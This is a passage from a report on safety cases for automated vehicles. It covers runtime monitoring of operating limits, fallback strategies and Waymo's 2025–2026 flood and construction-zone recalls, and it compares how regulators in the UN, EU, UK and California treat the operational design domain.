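For a self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start with a fault tree for a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and convert it into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. The network's inputs include fog, poor light, wet surfaces, the uncertainty of the car's object detector and the completeness of the detector's training data. As the car drives, it enters the current conditions into the network, which calculates how much confidence to place in the detector.

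They demonstrated the network in a driving simulator while a script changed the weather, but reported no detection or false-alarm rates. They also used simulated drives to refine the ODD's limits automatically. Read literally, one pair of learned rules oddly puts a fast car in rain above 18.4 mm/h inside its ODD when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres, but outside it when visibility is better. An engineer would need to explain such a rule before relying on it in a safety case.

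In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained monitors on about 6,100 road images to predict, from conditions such as weather, scene, brightness and contrast, when an object detector would miss something. They then measured the monitors' performance on other images. The table shows results for the most dangerous error, missing a stopped car ahead, as shares of all the images tested.

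| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Dangerous misses overlooked | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Salvi and colleagues' own monitor | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The neural network caught about 85 per cent of the dangerous misses, but it would have interrupted the car on three images out of four. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor rarely interrupted needlessly, but it caught none of the dangerous misses. They conclude that it can improve safety without making the car less available, but these figures support only the claim about availability. There were only about a dozen dangerous misses, so the monitors might rank differently on another set of images. Their monitor does have rules that people can read, which helps engineers decide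 which conditions to exclude from the ODD.

Other recent tests show the same trade-off between missed and false alarms. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) evaluated monitors that predict whether a car's planned path will lead to a collision. One monitor caught 34 to 54 per cent of collision episodes at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71 to 84 per cent at one every 30 seconds. In *BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when control will pass between a driver and an automated system, the best models caught 2 to 28 per cent of events, depending on the task, at one false alarm an hour.

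None of these tests measures how well a vehicle detects that it has left its ODD. Salvi and colleagues tested only images from inside the ODD and assumed that a separate monitor would detect exits. The tests therefore provide little direct evidence for G7.1, though they give reason to doubt a developer's claim that a monitor catches nearly everything and rarely raises a false alarm.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land using cameras, points out that the limits of the whole system do not always match the limits of the data used to train its learned components. On the campus, rain of 4 mm/h and low sun might each be within the ODD even though no training image shows them together. A monitor that checked each entry in the ODD would raise no alarm. The developers need a second check that compares the camera's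 images with the training data, and a rule for what the shuttle does when the two checks disagree.

### Narrower limits after a fault

A vehicle can also cross its limits without any change in its surroundings. If the shuttle loses some sensors, its current speed may no longer be safe. SACE therefore lets developers define a reduced operating domain, a tighter set of limits that applies after a particular fault. Colwell built this idea into a research car in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, a University of Waterloo thesis. The car updates its ODD as its capabilities change, so it can keep as much function as its remaining parts safely allow. Mut, Sauter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center pursue a similar idea in *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*.

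The stopping-distance formula shows what the tighter limits might be. If the shuttle loses its long-range sensors and the others can detect a small child only within 7 metres, it must stop within 6 metres to leave a 1-metre margin. On a wet road, that limits its speed to about 14 km/h. If the sensors work but the brakes lose half their force, the shuttle can travel at up to about 18 km/h and still stop within the original 15.5 metres. Each fault therefore needs its own limits, and two faults together may need tighter limits than either alone.

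Slowing down is one of three options that Hawkins and colleagues describe for a car that meets emergency roadworks. The car could keep driving itself but more slowly, keep its speed but only hold its lane while the driver does the rest, or slow down and share the driving in this way. Sharing the driving looks the least attractive, because it relies on a driver who may have stopped paying attention.

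All of this depends on detecting the fault. A camera that stops sending images is easy to notice, but one that has gradually drifted out of focus may not trigger the tighter limits. The developers therefore have to argue that the shuttle can detect both the weather and its own faults.

### Handing over to a person

Many systems return control to a human when they reach a limit, and how well this works depends on how long the human needs to take over safely. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over from an automated car. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost a kilometre in that time. Stabilising takes longer than reacting because a driver may have a hand on the wheel within seconds but still not understand the traffic.

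A car can usually give that much notice of a motorway exit, which is on its map, but not of sudden fog. CEDR, the association of European road authorities, notes that the earlier a vehicle has information, the more options it has for responding. Current methods for predicting takeovers give far less warning than drivers need. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested an alarm on 308 occasions when an automated driving system disengaged. The alarm detected 102 of these disengagements, with a median warning of one second, while giving false alarms in 2.3 per cent of uneventful periods.

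The driver may also be out of practice, because people drive less often as the automation improves. They also monitor it badly, because watching a machine is dull. They then have to take over in the unusual conditions that demand the most skill. Hawkins and colleagues add that a person who misunderstands what the system is doing may take control while it is driving safely.

Warg identifies three hazards in the handover itself:

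- Mode confusion, in which the driver and the system disagree about who is driving.
- An unfair transition, in which one of them has to take control without being ready or able to drive.
- Getting stuck in transition, in which the handover drags on for so long that it impairs the driving.

To find these hazards, the engineers write out every step of the exchange between driver and vehicle. At each step, they consider what would happen if the driver's understanding of who was in control differed from the system's recorded state. They use fault trees to trace the human errors and component failures that could cause this mismatch. For example, a driver might press the button to accept control just as the system withdraws its request. If the system registers the press but the driver sees the withdrawal, neither will be controlling the vehicle.

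How often a system hands back control also matters. Birch and colleagues propose, among other claims, that common, predictable conditions will not regularly cause the traffic-jam feature to hand back control. A feature that handed back control whenever it rained might manage each handover well and still expose its driver to hundreds of them. Having to support this claim also discourages developers from excluding ordinary weather from the ODD to make the rest of the argument easier.

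The campus shuttle has no driver, so any human help must come from elsewhere. A remote assistant might confirm that a path is clear or suggest another route, while the shuttle still does the driving. A remote driver would steer and brake directly. The safety case has to treat these differently, because remote driving constantly depends on a fast, reliable connection, whereas a shuttle waiting for advice can stand still. But the event that takes a vehicle outside its limits can also cut the connection, as in the drone's storm, or create more requests than the staff can answer, as in the San Francisco power cut. The argument therefore can't depend on someone being available, and the shuttle needs something safe to do by itself.

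### When stopping is dangerous

That last resort is the minimal risk condition, a stable state that the vehicle enters when it cannot safely continue. "Minimal" here means the lowest risk available in the circumstances, which may still be high.

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of these conditions to cope with different degrees of damage. The shuttle's might look like this:

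1. Continue at reduced speed to the next regular stop and let the passengers off.
2. Pull into the nearest lay-by.
3. Stop on the path with the hazard lights on.
4. Brake immediately, wherever it is.

Each step down requires less from the shuttle but usually leaves it in a worse place. The automated lorry in Warg's report goes almost straight to the third step. If the driver doesn't respond when the ODD is about to end, the lorry slows to a stop in its lane. This is easy to engineer because the lorry only has to stay in its lane and brake. But stopping on a busy motorway leaves a stationary lorry in front of fast traffic, possibly in the same fog that caused the stop.

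The shuttle's developers might use a rough calculation to choose between stopping and continuing. Suppose a cloudburst has begun and the nearest lay-by is 400 metres away. If the shuttle stops on the path, help takes 20 minutes to arrive, and the chance that a van hits it is 1 in 100,000 per minute. If it continues at 15 km/h, it reaches the lay-by in 1.6 minutes, but the chance of a collision is 1 in 20,000 per minute.

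| Choice | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| Stop on the path | 20 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 5,000 |
| Continue to the lay-by | 1.6 × 1/20,000 = 1 in 12,500 |

Driving on is five times as dangerous per minute, but safer overall because it takes so little time. If help could arrive within eight minutes, stopping at once would be safer. The calculation assumes that all collisions are equally serious and that there is no risk in the lay-by. The figure for driving in the cloudburst is also the hardest to support, because the developers have done most of their testing inside the ODD. A developer who wants the shuttle to keep going therefore needs some evidence from outside the ODD, such as track tests in much heavier rain than it allows.

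*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues, who found that the timing of a stop and the stopping strategy both affect how safely a vehicle comes through a fault. There are also some places where the shuttle should never stop, such as a level crossing, a fire station exit or a flooding road. Its map can mark the fixed places in advance, but the shuttle has to recognise rising water itself.

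Other machines may have no equivalent of parking at the roadside. A drone, for example, falls if it stops its motors. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a submersible that sinks below its permitted depth, where the safest response is to rise back into its ODD. A satellite that loses contact with the ground enters a safe mode, in which it points its solar panels at the sun and listens for commands. If an autonomous insulin pump loses its link to a patient's records, it may have to hold the infusion rate steady until the link returns or a nurse intervenes. This is safer than changing the rate without the missing information, but only for a while, because the patient's needs keep changing.

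Stopping can also move risk from one group to another. A shuttle that halts on a blind bend may protect its passengers from the storm but endanger the next cyclist who comes around it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers usually make such decisions on behalf of the people who bear the risk, and ask the engineers to document the basis for accepting it.

Finally, the developers must show that the shuttle carries out the chosen strategy. Loba and colleagues suggest measuring how often a triggered manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition. The result depends on how the developers define that condition. If any standstill counts, stopping on a level crossing would be recorded as a success. The definition should therefore specify where the shuttle may stop and how long it can safely stay there.

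## What happens to the argument after deployment?

A safety case describes a particular vehicle, its software and the place where it runs, and all three change once the service starts. For example, an engineer updates the shuttle's camera software, a company begins renting out scooters on the campus, and the university asks for a later last bus. SACE covers only the work before launch. Developers who want to keep claiming G0 (that the shuttle is sufficiently safe throughout its life) therefore need a way to notice when a claim is no longer true and to repair the argument.

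### Measuring whether a claim still holds

Under UL 4600, developers should watch for such changes using safety performance indicators. Each indicator consists of a claim, a measurement, and a value of that measurement that would count against the claim. Passenger numbers and punctuality do not qualify because no safety claim depends on them. The shuttle's indicators might include the following, with illustrative figures.

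| Claim | Indicator | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on the campus intensifies by no more than 0.8 mm/h each minute. | Fastest rise at the campus weather station | Any faster rise |
| The sensors detect a small child in plain view at 18 metres. | Distance at which the shuttle first detects each child | Any first detection below 18 metres |
| About 0.2 per cent of encounters are of a new type. | New types per 10,000 encounters | More than 30 |
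| A remote assistant answers within a minute. | Longest wait for an answer | Any longer wait |

The first row is a measurement of the weather, so it can reveal a problem before the shuttle does anything wrong. The developers used 0.8 to calculate that the shuttle must react when rain reaches 3.4 mm/h. If the weather station records a rise of 1.5 mm/h in one minute, putting 1.5 into the same formula gives 2.35 mm/h, so the current setting of 3.4 mm/h is too high.

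Some indicators count events that happen occasionally even when nothing is wrong, so the developers have to choose how many is too many. Suppose the shuttle brakes late for a pedestrian twice a month on average. If six late brakings in a month trigger a review, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in five years. But if the true rate doubles to four a month, the team will take nearly five months on average to notice. With a trigger of four, they would notice in under two months on average, but they would also have a false alarm about every seven months. Because the shuttle runs among children, the earlier warning seems worth a needless review about twice a year.

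A breached indicator shows that the evidence no longer supports a claim, but it doesn't prove that the shuttle is dangerous. The safety case should specify in advance what the operator will do while engineers investigate, such as halving the top speed or suspending the service, because managers who decide on the day will feel pressure to keep the shuttle running.

Indicators also miss problems that the shuttle does not detect, such as driving down a closed path that it failed to recognise as closed. The operator therefore needs other sources, such as reports from groundskeepers and police. Those reports should trigger a review, and so should incidents at other companies. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* describes how Zoox robotaxis got stuck in an area of Las Vegas that police had blocked off, and took about ten minutes to get out even with remote help. The shuttle's developers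 could check their own safety case against that event before a similar one happens on the campus.

### Re-arguing after an update

If the manufacturer replaces the software that finds pedestrians in the shuttle's camera images, the developers first trace which claims depend on it. The track tests of detection and the comparison between the simulator's camera and the real one now provide little evidence. The braking tests on each slope are unaffected.

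Some dependencies are easy to miss. For example, if the new software finds more pedestrians but takes a tenth of a second longer to report them, the shuttle loses 0.7 metres of its 2.5-metre stopping margin.

When an update repairs a fault, the argument must also show that the engineers found the real cause, that the change removes it, that the change causes no new harm, and that every vehicle has received the update. A company can prove from its records that every vehicle has the update, but proving that the change removes the cause takes time in service. Suppose the old software failed to slow the shuttle for one parked van in 50, and the developers want 95 per cent confidence that the new failure rate is below one in 500. They need about 1,500 passes without a failure, which takes 50 days at 30 vans a day. A first week of 210 passes without a failure would be good evidence that the update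 had helped, but the failure rate could still be as high as 1.4 per cent, seven times the target.

### Re-arguing for a wider ODD

Widening the ODD means revisiting more of the argument, because G1 then covers conditions in which nobody has tested the vehicle. For example, if the university wants the shuttle to run after dark, adding "dark" as a fifth kind of light creates 96 untested triples in the coverage table. If the sensors detect someone in dark clothing at only 12 metres, the shuttle can't drive at 25 km/h, so the new ODD needs a lower speed limit at night. At 20 km/h on a wet road, the shuttle stops in about 10.5 metres.

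Different people are also out in the evening, such as students walking home from the bar, so the developers have to repeat the search for hazardous scenarios. The argument about leaving the ODD changes too. A clock used to keep the shuttle in its depot after sunset, and the developers now have to deal with the night-time conditions this avoided, including broken street lamps.

Widening the ODD in small steps keeps each new argument manageable. The university might extend the service by one hour, collect data for a term and then decide about the next hour. But the steps should follow changes in the hazards, which aren't always spread evenly over the day. The hazards may differ more between the last bus before the bar closes and the first one after it than between noon and dusk.

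### Automating the upkeep

A survey by Cârlan and Gallina found that safety case maintenance is largely manual, costly and prone to error, and that methods for tracing the effects of a change tend to mark too much of the case as affected. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports these findings and proposes a way to automate part of the maintenance.

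One framework attaches machine-readable labels to the claims in a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram. A label can identify the monitor that watches an assumption, set the lowest acceptable confidence in a claim, or estimate how much work it would take to produce the claim's evidence again. When a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, any claim that depends on it is "reopened". After a change to the system, the framework sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Software then repeats the checks that take little work, and engineers handle the higher-stakes claims.

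Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the first stage, which applies before deployment. Their plugin rebuilds the GSN argument whenever results change in PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities from a model of the system. Engineers still have to link the results of the other verification tool by hand. The demonstration uses an illustrative robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slowing down when radiation passes one threshold and halting when it passes a second. It shows that software can keep a diagram consistent with a model, but it provides no evidence from a working robot that the monitors would reopen the right claims.

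A model checker can prove that the robot always halts above the second threshold, but not that halting is the right fallback. Engineers have to decide, before they write the model, whether the robot should stand still in dangerous radiation and wait for someone to fetch it.

Other researchers have worked on separate parts of the problem. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe monitors by Schleiss and colleagues that detect departures from design assumptions. They also describe work by Dong and colleagues in which software modifies the argument when it detects a hazard. Many of these methods, including Abeywickrama and colleagues' own, can attach a numerical confidence to each claim. Abeywickrama and colleagues use 0.95 as an example of a threshold, but if a conclusion needs ten independent claims and each holds with 95 per cent probability, the probability that all ten hold is only about 60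 per cent. The threshold would not cause any claim to be reopened, even though the conclusion would be in serious doubt.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's recent record shows what maintaining a safety argument involves for a large fleet on public roads. The company has not published its full safety case, so outsiders can only infer which of its claims each event in that record weakens.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle of junctions and forced drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

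Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

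To see how such a backlog forms, suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. A fleet of 500 cars that each ask for help once every two hours sends about four requests a minute, and nobody waits long. If 200 cars reach dark signals within five minutes, the assistants answer 100 of them in that time and the rest queue. The last car waits another five minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

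The blackout therefore undercut a claim about the fallback. Months of quick answers on ordinary days are good evidence that assistants can help one confused car, but little evidence that they can help when hundreds are confused at once. The outage also disrupted the mobile networks that the cars need to ask for help. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who dealt with each car separately might not have been able to clear the jam. SACE would not have exposed this problem because it covers only one system at a time.

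According to Axios, Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas later told a safety forum that the usual precaution had been counterproductive. The company concluded that its cars should sometimes proceed without an answer. That is a sensible response to the gridlock, but the safety argument now depends less on getting an answer and more on the car's ability to judge a dark junction correctly on its own. Waymo needs stronger evidence of that ability, and a count of successful crossings is not enough without the number that went badly.

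### April and May 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of freeway testing. This widened the conditions in which the public service operated, and it had trouble with roadworks the following spring.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo explains a recall and lists six events in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures. If closed roads lie outside Waymo's operational design domain (ODD), these events undercut the claim that the cars recognise the ODD's boundary. The highway authorities had planned the closures, so Waymo could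 have put them on the cars' maps instead of relying on the cars to read the signs.

Also on 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that the water swept it into a creek. The car recognised the hazard but did not respond safely, so the event counts against the fallback, and a better flood detector would not have helped.

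The same day, Waymo changed its maps and added weather controls to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the ODD while the company worked on the software. On 6 May it filed a recall covering 3,791 vehicles, with these limits as an interim remedy. NHTSA noted that a final remedy was still missing and required an amended report.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo gave NHTSA two possible causes, which might have acted together. Its software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the construction zone. The first cause would mean the scenario list was inadequate, because the engineers had not dealt properly with a work zone and another hazard at the same time. The second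 would be another failure of boundary recognition. In either case, the April measures were not enough, although they may have worked against the narrower problem of missed ramp signs. The committee restricted freeway driving on 19 May.

The flood limits failed on 20 May, when a storm hit Atlanta and another empty car got stuck on a flooded street. AJC (2026), the city's main newspaper, also described the journey of one of its own staff, Rachael Knudsen, whose Waymo got stuck three times:

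- The car tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
- It drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself.
- Under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water and got stuck again.

Her account suggests more than one failure. In the car park, a fallback manoeuvre led into the danger it was supposed to avoid. On the flooded road, unlike in San Antonio, the car apparently didn't slow down, which suggests it failed to recognise the flooding.

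Waymo said that the flooding began before any flash flood advisory, and that such alerts are only one of the inputs it uses. This reasonably explains why the limits failed, but it also shows their weakness, because a restriction that depends on forecasts protects a car only from floods that were forecast. Waymo did not answer AJC's question about how its cars would respond to a burst water main.

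The next day Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, with San Antonio still closed since April. It soon paused service in Nashville too, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* blamed a failed software patch, but the remedy in force was the set of limits on where and when the cars could drive. For the safety case, the Atlanta storm therefore showed that Waymo could not reliably keep its cars out of the excluded conditions, but it did not test the software safeguards still in development.

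### The June recall

Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the freeway events on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a driver. The company began installing new software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July, so the cars may have driven on freeways without passengers for the first month.

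For the remedy, Waymo made the software better at recognising construction zones and had it give them more weight against other hazards. A car would also slow down if it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and would respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo added measures to keep cars out of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

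Two of these improvements apply only after the car has detected that it may be in a construction zone. If it misses the cones altogether, they won't make it slow down. The measures for planned closures don't depend on detection, but they can't cover a lane that a crew closes without notice. Remote help is useful only if someone answers before a car at freeway speed reaches the workers.

### November 2026

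The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, found eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November in Waymo's recall documents, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo had relied on its June remedy to justify resuming freeway driving, and these incidents undermined that justification.

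A day later, highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco were holding back traffic, a manoeuvre police call a traffic break, when a Waymo car tried to get past them and drove briefly onto the shoulder. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles in construction zones, which would not help with a traffic break on a road without roadworks. The event mainly casts doubt on the scenario list, because the car may well have detected every police vehicle without recognising that together they formed a barrier.

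On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permits, barred the company from driverless operation on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and had continued despite the corrective actions after May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order applied only to California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, which was in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

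Flooding also caused problems again on 18 November, when several cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). If they had stopped short of the water, the response that failed in San Antonio had improved, but the fallback still left cars blocking the road. Waymo suspended the service during the storm. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company announced another pause before the next storm. Suspending service before the rain arrives is the most dependable way to keep cars out of floods, though it still relies on a forecast.

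On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy yet. The other followed a collision and concerned junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that the car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and the last signal still applied. The scenario list therefore needs the whole sequence, including the moment when the car loses sight of the officer. Waymo had already finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November.

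Press reports give conflicting numbers of recalled vehicles, partly because the recalls came close together and two of the figures look alike.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026 | May | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes |
| 26E035 | June | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones |
| 26E086 | November | 4,488 | Entering and staying in closed freeway lanes |
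| Manual traffic control | November | 4,488 | Responding wrongly to police signals |

The first two figures come from Waymo's filings, and the third and fourth come from Rivers. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that the November recalls covered 3,871 vehicles, but that number is from June.

### Did the fixes fail?

By the summer, Koopman and Yoshida, writing as Phil and Junko in *Weekly News*, argued that three of Waymo's recalls had each followed a quick fix that didn't work. The recalls involved floods, construction zones, and cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo had issued the school bus recall in December 2025 because some of its cars stopped for a bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the recall's software update worked, and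 Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo had installed it.

They also complained that Waymo took more than two months to issue the construction-zone recall and then had no remedy. The filings support this only in part. The committee restricted freeway driving within a day of the later events in both April and May, so the cars did not keep driving without restrictions for two months. In the version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy in general terms and promised an update, but it had begun installing the new software the day before. Their main criticism, that the fixes were not good enough, looks stronger after November than it did in June.

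Waymo responds that it restricted freeway driving voluntarily, told regulators promptly and filed the recalls as part of its normal safety process. It also cites its low crash rate and the absence of collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events. The crash rate is evidence about the fleet's driving as a whole, but closed lanes hardly affect it because the cars seldom encounter them. The lack of collisions is reassuring but weak evidence. If 11 cars enter closed lanes and none hits anything, the chance of a collision each time could still be as high as 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The people at risk include workers on foot.

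The incident counts don't show whether the June remedy helped. Waymo described 13 entries into construction zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These rates are hard to compare because the two sets may define incidents differently, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Waymo also has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly in either period. The nearly equal rates would mean the software had improved a great deal if the cars met ten times as many closures in the autumn, but barely improved if they met the same number.

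An indicator tied to the claim, such as the number of wrongful entries per 1,000 closures encountered, would resolve this. Waymo may track something like it internally. Publishing the figure would help outsiders more than another update of the overall crash rate, and the company could use it to decide when a fix works well enough to resume service.

The DMV will keep its restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), this means proving that the cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 correct encounters in a row, across different cone layouts, times of day and types of road. Waymo is still testing on freeways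 with a specialist behind the wheel. This protects the workers but complicates the count, because whenever the specialist takes over near the cones, engineers have to work out whether the car would have stayed out of the closure by itself.

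## What do regulators and other sectors require?

The California DMV could bar Waymo from freeways because the company drives under a permit that sets out where and when its cars may operate. Other regulators give these operating limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), less legal force, and they disagree about who should read the safety case.

### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted two versions of its rules for driverless vehicles because its members belong to two different treaties. Under the 1998 treaty, each country writes the global technical regulation into its own law. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that a country can either approve vehicles before sale or let manufacturers certify their own. Under the 1958 treaty, UN Regulation No. 185 uses type approval, in which one country's authority approves a type of vehicle and other members recognise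 its decision.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force, although AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, describes both versions as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July. The draft will become law six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object.

Manufacturers must submit a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, according to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026). They must also have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, and keep reporting on performance after launch (UN News, 2026). A co-chair of the drafting group explains in WP.29's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of the forum's session reports, that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

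That choice suits vehicles whose environments nobody can list in full, but it makes approval depend on how well officials can judge an argument. Two authorities could disagree about the same safety case, and the more lenient one's approval would still be valid abroad. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval. The British representative replied that it applied only to authorities that grant approval.

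Much of the detail about ODDs is in a separate guidance document, which GRVA's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) presented as a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines the ODD as belonging to a feature of the driving system, so a car with one feature for motorways and another for parking has two ODDs. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from a University of Warwick department, would make the safety case guidance cover links between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves. The shuttle's ODD contains such a link, because its top speed falls to 15 km/h when visibility drops below 200 metres. WMG also wanted a passage about new behaviours and traffic flows to mention new types of moving element, such as the electric scooters that arrived on the campus.

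### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle to describe the vehicle's ODD and safety concept in a documentation package. A national approval authority, or a testing organisation it appoints, assesses the package and tests the vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 and deals with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself with nobody inside.

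The 2022 regulation gives an indicative target of one death in 10 million hours of operation. To demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death, which is 750 million miles at an average of 25 mph. No manufacturer can do this before launch, so the authority has to rely mainly on the safety argument and other evidence.

EU approval allows a manufacturer to sell the vehicle, but member states still regulate where it may drive. One authority may therefore assess the operational design domain (ODD) while another chooses the streets. If neither checks the streets against the ODD, a vehicle approved for flat roads could end up on a hill, like the shuttle on its second campus.

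In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires two decisions. The vehicle first needs type approval, for which the government plans to assess the vehicle and its safety case against the UN regulation. The Secretary of State for Transport must then authorise it, after deciding that it can drive itself safely and legally. In June 2026, the UK government published ten draft principles for this second decision. The ninth would allow a vehicle to drive itself only within its design limits, and would require it to recognise those limits and have strategies for when it might exceed them. The tenth would require comparisons with human drivers to use data from similar places and circumstances.

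The draft sets the standard at a careful and competent human driver, the first of three options the Law Commission had consulted on. It has no numerical target, partly because British deployments will be too small in the short to medium term to show whether vehicles meet one. That reasoning is sound, given how many miles vehicles would have to drive to show this. However, the principles don't cover the safety of handing control back to a person, which other parts of the framework will address. A vehicle could therefore follow all ten principles while SACE's claim about transitions (G7.3) remained unsupported.

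The UK government has not yet decided what an applicant must submit for authorisation. Its consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* sets a target of the second half of 2027 for the secondary legislation that will implement the system.

### California's permit

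California gives the ODD the most direct legal force. The state's new deployment rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require a manufacturer to identify the ODD and certify that its vehicles are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode" outside it. No developer could sign a literal reading of this certification for a vehicle that sudden heavy rain could put outside its ODD mid-trip. But the application must also describe how the vehicle recognises bad weather and what it does outside its ODD, such as moving out of traffic and stopping. The rules therefore address much of what SACE's G7 does.

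The manufacturer also submits a "comprehensive description" of its safety case and evidence, covering functional safety, safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV reviews the description and may consult outside experts. Reviewers who see only a description can check that it addresses every topic, but will find it harder to spot a missing hazard or a weak step in the reasoning. Someone at the company must sign under penalty of perjury, which discourages lying but doesn't prevent honest oversights.

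California requires at least 100,000 test miles for a light vehicle and a million for a heavy one before commercial driverless service, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Even with no injury crashes, 100,000 miles would give an upper limit of 30 injury crashes per million miles, about eight times the human benchmark in Waymo's cities. The requirement is more useful as a check that the vehicle has encountered the conditions in its operational design domain (ODD), since the rules call for testing throughout that domain.

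A manufacturer needs fresh approval before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as a ban on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
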